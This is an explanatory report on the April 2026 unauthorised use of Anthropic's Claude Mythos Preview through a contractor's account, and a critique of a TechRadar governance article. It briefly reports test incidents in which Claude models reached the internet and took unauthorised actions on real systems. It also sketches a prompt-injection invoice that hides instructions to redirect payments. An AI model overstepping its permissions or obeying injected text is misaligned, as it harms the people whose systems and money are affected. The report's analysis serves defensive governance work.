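# The Anthropic Mythos leak and the warnings about enterprise AI governance

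## Claude Mythos, Project Glasswing and what companies mean by AI governance

Claude Mythos is a series of large language models from Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company. Anthropic announced the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On the same day, a small private group on the chat service Discord began using it without permission through an outside contractor's systems. Bloomberg reported the episode on 21 April, and the press called it a leak. The outsiders could send the model requests and read its answers, but no one has reported that the model itself was stolen.

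In *Anthropic's Mythos leak hands enterprises a timely warning*, an opinion article that TechRadar Pro published on 9 July 2026, Rob Stone told companies that the conditions behind the leak exist in most of their AI projects. Stone is a general manager at SS&C Blue Prism, which sells automation software. His article begins with Anthropic losing control of who was using its model, then turns to companies that may lose control of what their AI does. Both problems are called AI governance.

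### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, attributes the model's skill in security to its general strength in programming and reasoning. Mostly without human guidance, the model could find vulnerabilities (mistakes in a program that an attacker could use) and build exploits (working methods of using them). Many vulnerabilities go unnoticed for years because few people have the expertise to find them, and even fewer can build the exploit. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview found several flaws and chained them together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

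The second skill worried Anthropic more. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn single flaws into small footholds and then combine those footholds into a complete attack. They said this was one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The hardest test the model completed was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and no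 penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had network access.

A tool that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it, and Anthropic planned to give the repairers a head start. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic said it was withholding the model from general release because of the large increase in its capabilities. The company still hoped to sell models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It also expected the head start to be short. In June, it predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six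 to twelve months.

### Who received it

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The announcement named eleven outside partners: three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), the device and chip makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic listed itself as the twelfth. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. Participants could use the model through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

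Accounts of the leak, including Stone's, often give the number of companies as 40. Anthropic later gave a figure of roughly 50 initial partners, which fits eleven named partners and some 40 others. Neither figure shows how many people could use the model. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the software security firm Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, which in his view made a leak nearly inevitable. His figure is an outside estimate, but the reasoning is sound because each organisation adds its own employees, and often its contractors' employees, to the number of people with access.

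On 2 June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in fields the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Organisations had been lobbying for a place since April, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

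### Fable and the later versions of Mythos

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on one new model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing's members. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable for signs of cybersecurity work, biology or chemistry, or distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a rival. If a classifier flags the request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic notifies the customer. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that it had tuned the classifiers so cautiously that they would catch some harmless requests.

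Anthropic suspended both models within days, after a directive from the US government, and restored them at the start of July. In August it began offering Mythos 5 through its scanning product, Claude Security. Customers can have the model search their own code and give them a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask it for an exploit. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) distinguishes this access to a model's results from direct access, which lets a user try to steer the model towards harm.

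Version 5.1 of both models followed on 1 September, with Fable again on general sale and Mythos limited to vetted partners. Developers had complained about how often the safeguards interrupted them, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the safeguards in the new version would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions. Anthropic released the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the two still share one underlying model but have different guardrails.

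The name Mythos no longer reliably indicates which abilities Anthropic restricts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page reports scores of 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyberattack skill. Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, more than Mythos 5.1, a model from two months earlier. Anthropic now restricts who can use its models with fewer safeguards, and its access programme covers the Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

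### An agent that pays invoices

The rest of the vocabulary is easier to follow with an example. Suppose a manufacturer receives several hundred invoices a week and wants software to read them and pay the valid ones.

A model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text or images and produces text. Given an invoice for €4,200 from a supplier of steel brackets, it can write that the amount matches the order, but it cannot make the payment.

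The model runs in a data centre that belongs to the AI company or a cloud provider. The manufacturer's software sends requests to it over the internet at a network address called an endpoint. Each request includes a credential, often a long secret string called an API key, which the provider uses to recognise a paying customer. Anyone with the address and a working credential can use the model, including people the provider never approved. The Discord group guessed Mythos Preview's address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), and a contractor's employee appears to have helped it gain access.

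To get the invoices paid, the manufacturer's programmers connect the model to tools for opening the accounts mailbox, looking up purchase orders and submitting payments to the bank. The software sends the model an invoice and a list of these tools. The model replies with a request to look up the order, and the software does so and returns the result. The model then compares the invoice with the order and requests a payment, which the software submits. A model connected to tools so that it can take actions as well as produce text is an AI agent. The connection makes errors more harmful, because an agent that accepts a forged invoice sends money to a thief, while a model without tools only writes a wrong sentence, which an employee may notice.

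Few companies build all of this themselves. The manufacturer hires a contractor, whose staff use the contractor's own laptops and servers to test the agent, log in to the payment records and send requests to the model. Those machines are a vendor environment, meaning computer systems run by or for an outside contractor, through which its staff reach a client's data or models. The manufacturer may have strict rules about passwords, devices and the accounts of people who leave, but in the vendor environment those rules hold only as far as the contract requires them and somebody checks that they are followed.

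Finally, the agent needs limits on what it may do. For example, it may pay only suppliers already on file, and only up to €5,000. A named employee must approve larger payments, and the finance director can switch the agent off. The systems that set and enforce such limits form the control plane, a term from computer networks, where the control plane works out the routes and other equipment carries the traffic. A €5,000 limit enforced by the payment system holds whatever the model writes, whereas one that exists only in the agent's instructions may fail if the model misreads it or a cleverly worded invoice tricks the model into ignoring it. Stone complains that large companies' control planes are more likely to exist in strategy documents than in tested systems.

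### Three things called AI governance

In one sense, AI governance means a laboratory's control over who may use its models. Crespo, in *Claude Mythos*, an opinion article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, treats Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview as governance of this kind and compares it with the handling of other high-risk technologies. Since April, Anthropic has made this control more formal by replacing its list of chosen partners with an application process. *Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming reported flaws. Individuals can apply for it with a passport or similar document and, if asked, a live photograph of themselves. Red Team Access, for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test systems, allows up to 75 approved users.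 Specialized Access, for tests on systems such as power grids and those that move money between banks, allows up to 25, and Glasswing's members are moving into this tier. Applicants must also attest to their own security measures, which for the upper two tiers include background checks and devices that the organisation controls. The user limits bear directly on Lindner's point because they restrict the number of people, whereas the published figures for Glasswing gave the number of organisations.

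When companies talk about AI governance, they usually mean enterprise AI governance, which is the set of rules, owners, technical controls and checks an organisation uses to decide what its AI may do and to answer for it. For the manufacturer, it covers the €5,000 limit, the list of approved suppliers, the record of each payment and the name of the person responsible when a payment goes wrong. Anthropic decides none of this, even if the agent runs on an Anthropic model. Stone writes about governance in this sense and recommends four controls: limits on what an agent can reach, records of what it did, points at which people step in, and checks on suppliers and models.

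Governments regulate both laboratories and the companies that use their models. In June, a US government directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service, though it relied on Anthropic's control of its own endpoints. Government and company control also overlap in Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the US government review every application together.

The April leak was a failure of the first kind, because people used Mythos without Anthropic's approval. Nobody has reported that a company's agent exceeded its permissions or made an improper payment, and Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor environment. Either kind of control can fail while the other works. For example, even if Anthropic had kept the Discord group away from Mythos, the manufacturer's agent could still pay forged invoices.

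The contractor connects the leak to Stone's warning. Anthropic let people reach its model from systems that another firm ran, and the manufacturer does the same with its payment records. Stone blames the leak on failures in vendor access, identity controls and contractual oversight, and argues that the same three determine whether a company can account for its own agents. Whether the leak supports his argument depends on which of those failures took place.

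## How outsiders reached Mythos on the day it was announced

The press has used "the Mythos leak" for two separate events. In the first, in March 2026, Anthropic left draft blog posts about the model in a data store that anyone on the internet could open. Fortune reported the exposure on 26 March, twelve days before Anthropic announced Mythos. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, attributed the exposure to a security lapse. The drafts described the model but did not give anyone access to it.

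Outsiders did use Mythos in April, though the word "leaked" in that headline is misleading. A leaked model is usually one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, have been copied by someone who can then run the model on their own computers for as long as they like. As far as anyone has reported, the Discord group only sent requests to servers that Anthropic or its partners operated, and Anthropic could refuse those requests once it identified them.

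The March leak may have helped the group behind the April leak a little by revealing the new model's name, which the group needed to guess where to find the model. But Anthropic itself published the name on 7 April, so the March leak gave the group at most twelve days to prepare, and no account of the April leak mentions any preparation.

### One anonymous source

Almost everything known about the April leak comes from one article, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Its reporters relied on documents and one person, who asked for anonymity out of fear of reprisal. Other outlets mostly repeated the article, adding comments from security executives and sometimes details that do not match Bloomberg's.

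Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, a post on a technology discussion site, reproduces the longest freely available passage of the original. The passage's wording suggests that the anonymous source was a participant. The group got in partly by using access that "the person had as a worker at a third-party contractor", and throughout the passage "the person" is the one talking to the reporters. If so, the source knew firsthand how the group reached the model, but also had a motive to describe the access as legitimate and the group as harmless.

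According to The Next Web, the group gave the reporters screenshots and a live demonstration to support the source's account. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could access the model that day, but much weaker evidence of how the group first got in or what its members asked the model when no reporter was present.

### LiteLLM and Mercor

The chain of events starts with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets a company's software send requests to many AI models in one format. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised it. Companies build tools like this into their own systems, so an attacker who controls the tool may get into all of those systems at once.

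Attackers reached companies including Mercor this way. Mercor is a startup that recruits people to train AI models and works with several leading developers. A second hacking group, Lapsus$, had already picked Mercor as a target and used the LiteLLM compromise to get in. It allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including Mercor recruits' profiles and personal details. Mercor also handles the AI companies' data. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach, and Mercor faces several class actions over the personal information.

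Tom's Hardware, citing TechCrunch, blames the LiteLLM compromise on fake security credentials from Delve, a supplier to LiteLLM. Delve helps companies obtain security certificates, so "credentials" here probably means certificates, not passwords. A worthless certificate can hide poor security from customers, but it does not give an attacker access. The fake credentials are therefore part of the background to the compromise, but it is doubtful that they caused it.

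According to the anonymous source, the stolen Mercor data mattered to the Discord group because it revealed the format Anthropic had used for the online locations of its other models. The lawsuits and paused contracts are public evidence of the Mercor breach, but only the source connects it to Mythos. No account describes the Discord group breaking into Mercor or LiteLLM. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes the Mercor material as publicly available, which would explain how a group of hobbyists got it.

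The evidence does not show that the breach at Mercor caused the one at Anthropic, although Tom's Hardware concludes that it did. The group used its channel to hunt for information about unreleased models, and its members ran bots that searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and other unsecured pages for details that AI companies had left there. The Next Web attributes the group's guess to its familiarity with Anthropic's addresses and does not mention Mercor. The members collected such details as a hobby and might well have found the address format elsewhere, and they could not have used it without an account that Anthropic's systems would accept.

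### The contractor's account

The group had such an account because of one member's work. The passage on Slashdot says that a company for which the source had done contract work gave them permission to use Anthropic's models and software for evaluating them. Evaluators set a model tasks and judge its answers, often before the model goes on sale, so an evaluator's account would be valuable to a group that hunts for unreleased models.

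Later accounts disagree about whose credentials the group used and how it got them. *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, a post by PointGuard AI, which sells AI security, refers to compromised contractor credentials, which normally means they were stolen. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* says the group exploited shared accounts and API keys that belonged to vendors. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) and The Decoder both say the credentials belonged to a member of the group who worked for a contractor.

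The second version is better supported because it agrees with the longest available passage of the original article. On that evidence, a contractor's worker had valid credentials for evaluating models and used them for a purpose Anthropic had not approved. This kind of misuse is harder to notice than theft because no victim reports a stolen password and the login comes from an authorized user.

It is less clear whether the person still worked for the contractor. The Next Web describes a current employee, but Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* says the contractor's credentials "still functioned", which suggests the work had ended. The original passage mentions contract work the person had performed, which fits either reading. If the work had ended, the mistake was failing to remove an old account; otherwise, it was giving a valid account too much access. The Next Web is the more careful source,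 and Breached.company also gets the launch date wrong.

The accounts also don't explain how the other members used the model. Tom's Hardware says that the worker opened it up to "colleagues", apparently meaning the Discord group and not the contractor's staff. The worker may have given the credentials to the other members, whom neither Anthropic nor the contractor had ever checked, or may only have passed along their requests or shown them the results.

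No one has named the contractor either, but it was probably not Mercor. Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons, yet identified Mercor as the source of the naming details. However, the subtitle of the Breached.company article has the group entering "Through Mercor's Backdoor", which suggests that they used Mercor's systems.

### Guessing the address

The group had a working account but still had to find the model. The source called this step an educated guess based on the format of Anthropic's other addresses. The real format is not public, but suppose, hypothetically, that an evaluator had already used two unreleased models at addresses ending in "alpha-preview" and "beta-preview". Once Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the evaluator could try the same address with "mythos-preview" at the end. A guess this simple would explain how the group could get in on the day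 of the announcement.

Having the correct address should not have been enough to reach Mythos, because a well-built server also checks who is sending a request (authentication) and whether that sender may use the particular model (authorisation). The contractor's account would pass the first check because it was genuine. The second check either did not exist for Mythos or let the account through.

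Nothing published so far shows how that happened, but there are at least two possibilities. Anthropic may have given evaluators a general permission for unreleased models, which covered Mythos as soon as it went online. Or Anthropic may have approved the contractor as a company to use Mythos, and the contractor failed to limit which of its workers could use it. The first would be mainly Anthropic's mistake and the second mainly the contractor's.

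Outside commentators have tended to blame the contractor's side. The Next Web wrote that the group had exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor, more than it had bypassed Anthropic's security. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach had needed only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". His summary closely matches the source's account. The Next Web's conclusion is less certain because it depends on Anthropic's own checks having worked as intended, which the outcome gives some reason to doubt.

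Shane Fry, an executive at the security company RunSafe, says in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the group found Mythos just by changing a model name. Fry had no part in the events, so the source's account of a guessed location carries more weight. But the two accounts may describe the same act. Some services give every model its own address, while others, including Anthropic's public one, receive all requests at a single address and read the model's name from a field in the request. On the second kind of service, guessing a model's location would only require typing a different name.

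### Two weeks of use

Bloomberg reported that the group first used Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Anthropic's announcement and Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) date that release to 7 April. Breached.company wrongly dates it to 10 April. Only the source and the documents shown to the reporters support the claim that the group got in on launch day rather than a few days later.

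If the source is right about when they started, the members used Anthropic's most closely restricted model regularly for two weeks. They still had access when the article appeared late in the evening of 21 April, London time. There is no public sign that Anthropic had noticed their access before the reporters approached it.

The source said that the group had asked Mythos for things like simple websites and had sent it no requests related to cybersecurity. According to the source, the members wanted to play with new models and did not want to cause damage, but they also chose these tasks to keep Anthropic from detecting them. This second reason shows that they knew Anthropic would stop them if it found out. It also makes the claim of harmless use somewhat more believable, since requests for exploits would have been the most likely to draw attention.

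Nobody outside can check the claim, because the screenshots show only the requests that the group chose to share. A complete list could come only from Anthropic's or the contractor's records, if they kept them, and neither has published such a list. The Next Web also pointed out that good intentions offer little protection when the tool can write working exploits by itself. If one member had changed their mind during those two weeks, the others could have done little about it.

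The source's most serious claim, which got less attention, was that the group also had access to "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". If that is true, the weakness had existed for some time and covered a whole class of models, rather than being an oversight in the rush to launch Mythos. That would be consistent with evaluators having one general permission. The claim rests on the source alone. The published accounts mention a demonstration of Mythos but not of the other models, and Anthropic's statement named only Mythos Preview.

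Claims of a wider breach also circulated online, along with screenshots that supposedly showed Anthropic's internal pages for managing users, running experiments and tracking the models' performance and costs. Botcrawl, a security news site, advised readers to treat these claims separately from the reported use of Mythos, because neither outside reporting nor a response from Anthropic supported them.

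### What Anthropic confirmed and denied

An Anthropic spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Arab News that the company was looking into a report that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through a vendor environment. The company said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. It did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment.

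Read strictly, Anthropic's statement confirmed an investigation but not the access. Anthropic did not dispute the report, however, and it placed the alleged access in a vendor environment, which supported an important part of the source's story. It did not mention the Mercor data, the guessed address, the length of the access or the other unreleased models. Hill noted in *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic's Mythos AI System* that Anthropic had not confirmed how far the access went or how long it lasted.

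The denial is also narrower than it seems. Anyone who used Mythos was using a model that Anthropic controlled, wherever the request came from. So when Anthropic said that its own systems were unaffected, it can only have meant that it saw no sign of the group going further, such as into its internal network or to the model's weights. The investigation was only a day or so old, so "no evidence" may mean either that the company had looked and found nothing or that it had not finished looking.

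Anthropic had reasons to choose its words carefully. It was suing the US Department of Defense, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web noted that Anthropic's case relied partly on the argument that it strictly controls access to its most capable models. Admitting that hobbyists had been using Mythos for two weeks would have weakened that argument. This does not make the statement false, but it is a reason not to read more into it.

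Anthropic does not appear to have published any outcome of the investigation. Its best-known security reports of the summer concern a different problem, in which its models got into other people's systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, discusses three incidents that Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier. Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real computers because somebody had misconfigured an outside firm's test environment. The post also covers a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

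Anthropic published a second post, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on 9 September. It added a fourth incident, from January, and described a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. The search looked through Anthropic's own tests and training runs for models that had reached the internet. It was not designed to find people who had gained access to a model, and a Discord member asking Mythos for a simple website would not have stood out.

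In both the April leak and the summer's incidents, an outside firm that Anthropic had hired to test its models gave the models, or the people around them, more access than Anthropic intended. All four incidents in the September post took place in evaluations that a single outside partner had built, and the Discord group got in through a company that evaluated Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that the two companies are the same.

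### What is still unknown

The largest gap is the contractor's identity. Without it, outsiders can't learn what the contract required, whether Anthropic ever checked that the contractor complied, or what happened to the contractor afterwards. Stone blames weak vendor access, weak identity controls and poor contractual oversight. The evidence for the first two is good, at least if weak identity controls means that a genuine account opened a model it should not have opened. Poor contractual oversight is a guess, because the contractor may have broken a strict contract or complied with a loose one.

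The number of users is also uncertain. Bloomberg reported "a handful" in a private forum, but no one has given a figure. The size of the Discord channel does not show how many there were, because some members may not have used the model.

Nobody has said when the access ended. It still worked when the reporters saw it. Anthropic presumably closed it soon after learning of it, but has not confirmed this or said whether it also closed the route to the other unreleased models that the source mentioned.

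It is also unknown whether anyone else used the same route. The Discord group did not have exclusive access to the Mercor data, and workers at other contractors presumably held similar accounts. David Lindner of Contrast Security, who thought a leak was almost inevitable, told Fortune that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He inferred this from how easy the access had been and offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion.

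In June, TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026), from a Taiwanese technology site, relayed the American outlet Semafor's account of why the US government had placed export controls on Mythos. The reasons included security weaknesses and possible risks to national security. An organisation with links to China had also reportedly gained access to an Anthropic model. No published evidence connects that organisation with the contractor's account or the Discord group. It may have gained access by the same route, by another, or through an authorised customer.

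## The TechRadar warning and the evidence for it

Stone published his article eleven weeks after Bloomberg reported the April leak. Anthropic had released no findings from its investigation by then, and Stone does not claim inside knowledge. He uses the leak as the opening example in an argument about how other companies use AI.

TechRadar Pro ran Stone's article in Perspectives, its section for outside contributors, with a notice that the views were his own. Stone does not mention any products from his employer, SS&C Blue Prism. But the company sells automation software, so it benefits if readers conclude that agents are already everywhere and that controlling them speeds up business. Both claims therefore need evidence beyond his word.

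### The argument

Stone writes that many people could reach Mythos because Anthropic had given it to dozens of companies, each with its own contractors, and that many security experts considered a breach only a matter of time. He calls the conditions behind the leak "structural" and argues that most companies run AI under the same conditions. Their agents already work in live systems and across contractors' networks, often without anyone having mapped what the agents can see, what they can do and when they must hand a decision to a person. Since only one company in five has a mature way of governing agents, he concludes that the rest should build controls before they have a breach of their own.

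He recommends four controls, which are easiest to picture with the manufacturer's invoice agent:

- **Access control and least privilege.** The agent gets only the access its present task needs, so it can open purchase orders but not the payroll.
- **Auditability and decision traceability.** The company keeps enough records to reconstruct why the agent paid a particular bill.
- **Human-in-the-loop and fail-safe controls.** A person approves the riskiest payments and can pause the agent or reverse what it has done.
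- **Supplier and model provenance.** The company knows where its model came from and how it tends to fail, and its contracts make suppliers disclose changes and accept liability for serious failures.

He suggests that companies start by rehearsing a breach, mapping what their agents can access and demanding more openness from vendors. He says companies that do this early will benefit, because governance "unlocks speed". He cites the Financial Stability Board's contact with Anthropic as a sign that regulators will soon expect such controls.

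Most of Stone's argument depends on generalizing from Anthropic to other companies, and he gives little evidence for doing so. He describes no company whose agent did damage because these controls were missing. His evidence about companies in general is the one-in-five figure, and he names no source for it.

### Checking the facts

Stone writes that the Discord group gained access to the model on the day of Mythos Preview's "public release". Anthropic announced the model publicly that day but released it only to selected organisations. Stone evidently knows this, because he later discusses Anthropic's choice to withhold the model. The slip matters because there would have been no leak if the public had been free to use Mythos.

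He also warns that Mythos "will not be the last model to escape its controlled environment". But outsiders gained access to Mythos; the model did not escape. To prevent an escape, a company would restrict the model's own internet connections, whereas to keep intruders out, it would check the accounts of the people using the model. "Escape" better describes the incidents that Anthropic disclosed three weeks later. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that in those incidents Claude models got out of test environments and into the systems of three organisations.

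By July, the statement that Anthropic had withheld Mythos was outdated, because Fable 5, a model of the same class, was on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months before Fable's release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable's June suspension had also ended. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reported that the Commerce Department dropped its export controls after Anthropic made security commitments. Customers regained access to Fable eight days before Stone's article appeared.

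This history weakens the lesson Stone draws from the withholding, that "capability outpaces governance". Anthropic says it needed about two months to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release. It reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing the safeguards on many kinds of request. However, Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. Governance did lag behind capability in April, but by July the lag was much smaller than Stone's readers would think.

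Stone's most important factual claim is that failures in vendor access, identity controls and contractual oversight enabled the leak. Anthropic had confirmed none of these, and there is no public evidence about the contract. Stone may be right about all three, but he presents an inference from press reports as an established finding.

He does not name the experts who thought the leak was inevitable either. David Lindner of Contrast Security could be one of them, but he told Fortune so after the leak, with the benefit of hindsight.

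### People using a model and agents taking actions

In the April leak, people used a model without permission. As far as anyone has reported, the model did only what they asked. Stone's remedies are mostly for agents, which can do harm even when everyone involved has permission to use them.

A thief could send the manufacturer an invoice with an instruction, hidden in tiny white text, for the agent to replace a supplier's bank details with the thief's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent has the right credentials, the employees who run it are honest, and the thief never logs in to anything, but the manufacturer loses money if the agent follows the instruction. Nothing like this happened in the leak, so the leak is not evidence of how common the problem is or which defence works against it.

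Three of Stone's four controls fit the leak poorly because the problem was who had access to Mythos. Having a person approve an agent's risky actions would not have helped when a Discord member asked Mythos for a simple website, since that request involved no risky action. Stone wants records that explain why an agent acted, but Anthropic needed to know who was sending the requests. His advice on provenance is for companies that buy models, but the company that needed closer checking in April was Anthropic's own contractor. Least privilege fits best, although Stone applies it to agents and the leak involved a person with too much access.

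Stone also advises companies to "treat agents like employees", giving them their own identities and revocable access that starts when a task requires it. The leak is an awkward example for this advice, because the contractor's worker had an identity and a genuine account and still used Mythos without approval. If a company manages its contractors' accounts badly, managing its agents the same way will not make it much safer.

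Stone can reasonably reply that, whether a login opens a model or an agent, the company has to know whose account is making a request, limit what its vendors' staff can reach, and check that the limits hold. If one of the testers at the manufacturer's contractor keeps a working login after the work ends, the tester might get some free use of a model, much as the Discord group did, but with access to the invoice agent the tester could have it pay a bill. The same mistake does far more harm with the agent and is harder to undo. Anthropic could refuse the group's next request as soon as it identified the account, but the manufacturer may never recover a payment that has already reached a thief's bank.

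The reply justifies treating the leak as a warning about accounts, vendors and access, which are the concerns of Stone's first control and of the contracts in his fourth. It does not give companies a reason to record a model's reasoning or to have people approve payments. Those measures may well be worthwhile, but the case for them rests on problems such as prompt injection, which would exist even if no outsider had accessed Mythos.

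The manufacturer would also attract different intruders than Anthropic did. The Discord group hunted for unreleased models as a hobby, and Mythos was the most talked-about one. Hobbyists have little reason to break into invoice software, so the manufacturer has fewer curious intruders to worry about than Anthropic had, but a larger share of its intruders will want to steal something.

### Other readings of the leak

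Other writers drew narrower conclusions. The Next Web called the leak as much a vendor security failure as a failure to govern a model. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, stressed the group's use of ordinary, well-known techniques and recommended closer scrutiny of AI vendors. On this reading, it hardly matters that the stolen access was to an AI model. A contractor's worker could have misused a payroll system account in the same way, and companies had rules for contractors' accounts long before they used AI agents.

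This reading fits the evidence about the group's route best. It also implies that Stone's warning is valid but not new. However, it blames the vendor too much, when the decisive mistake may have been Anthropic's.

Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* treated the leak as a failure of restricted release. A group of hobbyists had access to Mythos while CISA, the US agency that helps protect the country's critical computer systems, did not. Anthropic had also not published a full list of the organisations it had chosen for access. Tech Brew concluded that measured rollouts do not work unless the perimeter is secure, and that other groups might already have gained access.

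If that is the main lesson, it applies to the few laboratories that withhold models and has little to do with a manufacturer's invoices. It also goes further than the known evidence supports. Defenders still got the head start Anthropic had planned, and the only unauthorised users identified so far seem to have built websites. The Next Web's judgement that the access undermined the plan "without entirely defeating it" is more accurate, though it would need to change if criminals or a foreign government turned out to have used the same route.

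Crespo's opinion piece for IAPP treats the decision to restrict Mythos as an example of governance coming before deployment, while Stone's article cites it as proof that governance is behind. Both can be right, since Anthropic did not yet have safeguards for a wider release and held the model back for that reason. Crespo compares the restriction with aviation, where manufacturers must demonstrate that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, and with nuclear technology, where some risks are too great for unrestricted use. He also writes that safety is never assumed in aviation, and that regulators expect continuous monitoring after an aircraft enters service. Anthropic did not meet that standard, since hobbyists used Mythos for two weeks, apparently without the company noticing.

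One could also argue that the episode was overblown. The group reportedly did not use the model's hacking capabilities, Anthropic found no sign of damage to its own systems, and nine weeks later anyone could buy access to a model of the same class.

The last point is weaker than it looks, because Fable's buyers did not get what the Discord group had, which was Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had judged too dangerous to sell. Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards kept it from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tests, although nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests. Mythos Preview's unauthorised users did no reported harm because they chose harmless tasks, and Anthropic's controls had no part in that choice. Shane Fry of RunSafe similarly told eSecurity Planet that even users who only wanted to explore had shown how easily outsiders can reach such systems. The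 known damage was small, but access control did fail, and companies can learn from that without assuming the damage was greater.

### Where "one in five" comes from

Stone writes that only one in five enterprises has a mature governance model for autonomous agents. He probably took the figure from *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a report by the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte, in which 21% of companies reported "a mature model for governance of autonomous agents". The similar wording makes coincidence unlikely.

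Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior people, from directors to board members, in 24 countries in August and September 2025, and published the results in January. Half worked in IT and half in other parts of the business, and 1,200 worked in the United States. Each had some influence over their organisation's AI or helped to manage it. Every organisation had at least one AI system in daily use, and Deloitte describes the group as being on the leading edge of AI. The figure therefore applies to companies that had already adopted AI, not to enterprises in general.

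The report does not define "mature". Deloitte prints the survey question beneath most of its charts, but gives the 21% without a question, a chart or the other answer options. Readers cannot tell whether the remaining 79% had no governance for agents, had a partly finished version, or had a working one that they did not call mature.

In the same survey, only 23% of companies used agents to at least a moderate extent, and a company with no agents has no pressing need for a mature way to govern them. If the 21% were largely the same companies as the 23%, nearly all the companies that relied on agents had governance they considered mature. Stone's alarm would be justified if the two groups were mostly different, because most companies that relied on agents would then lack such governance. Deloitte's report does not show how much the groups overlap.

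The 23% also conflicts with Stone's statement that agents are already embedded in the everyday work of most large enterprises. He may have been right by July 2026, since the survey was ten months old and agents had improved quickly since then. But the 21% was equally old, and he uses it to describe the present. He also says that deployment had accelerated sharply "across the same period", which Deloitte did not measure. It asked companies about their plans, and 74% expected to use agents at least moderately within two years.

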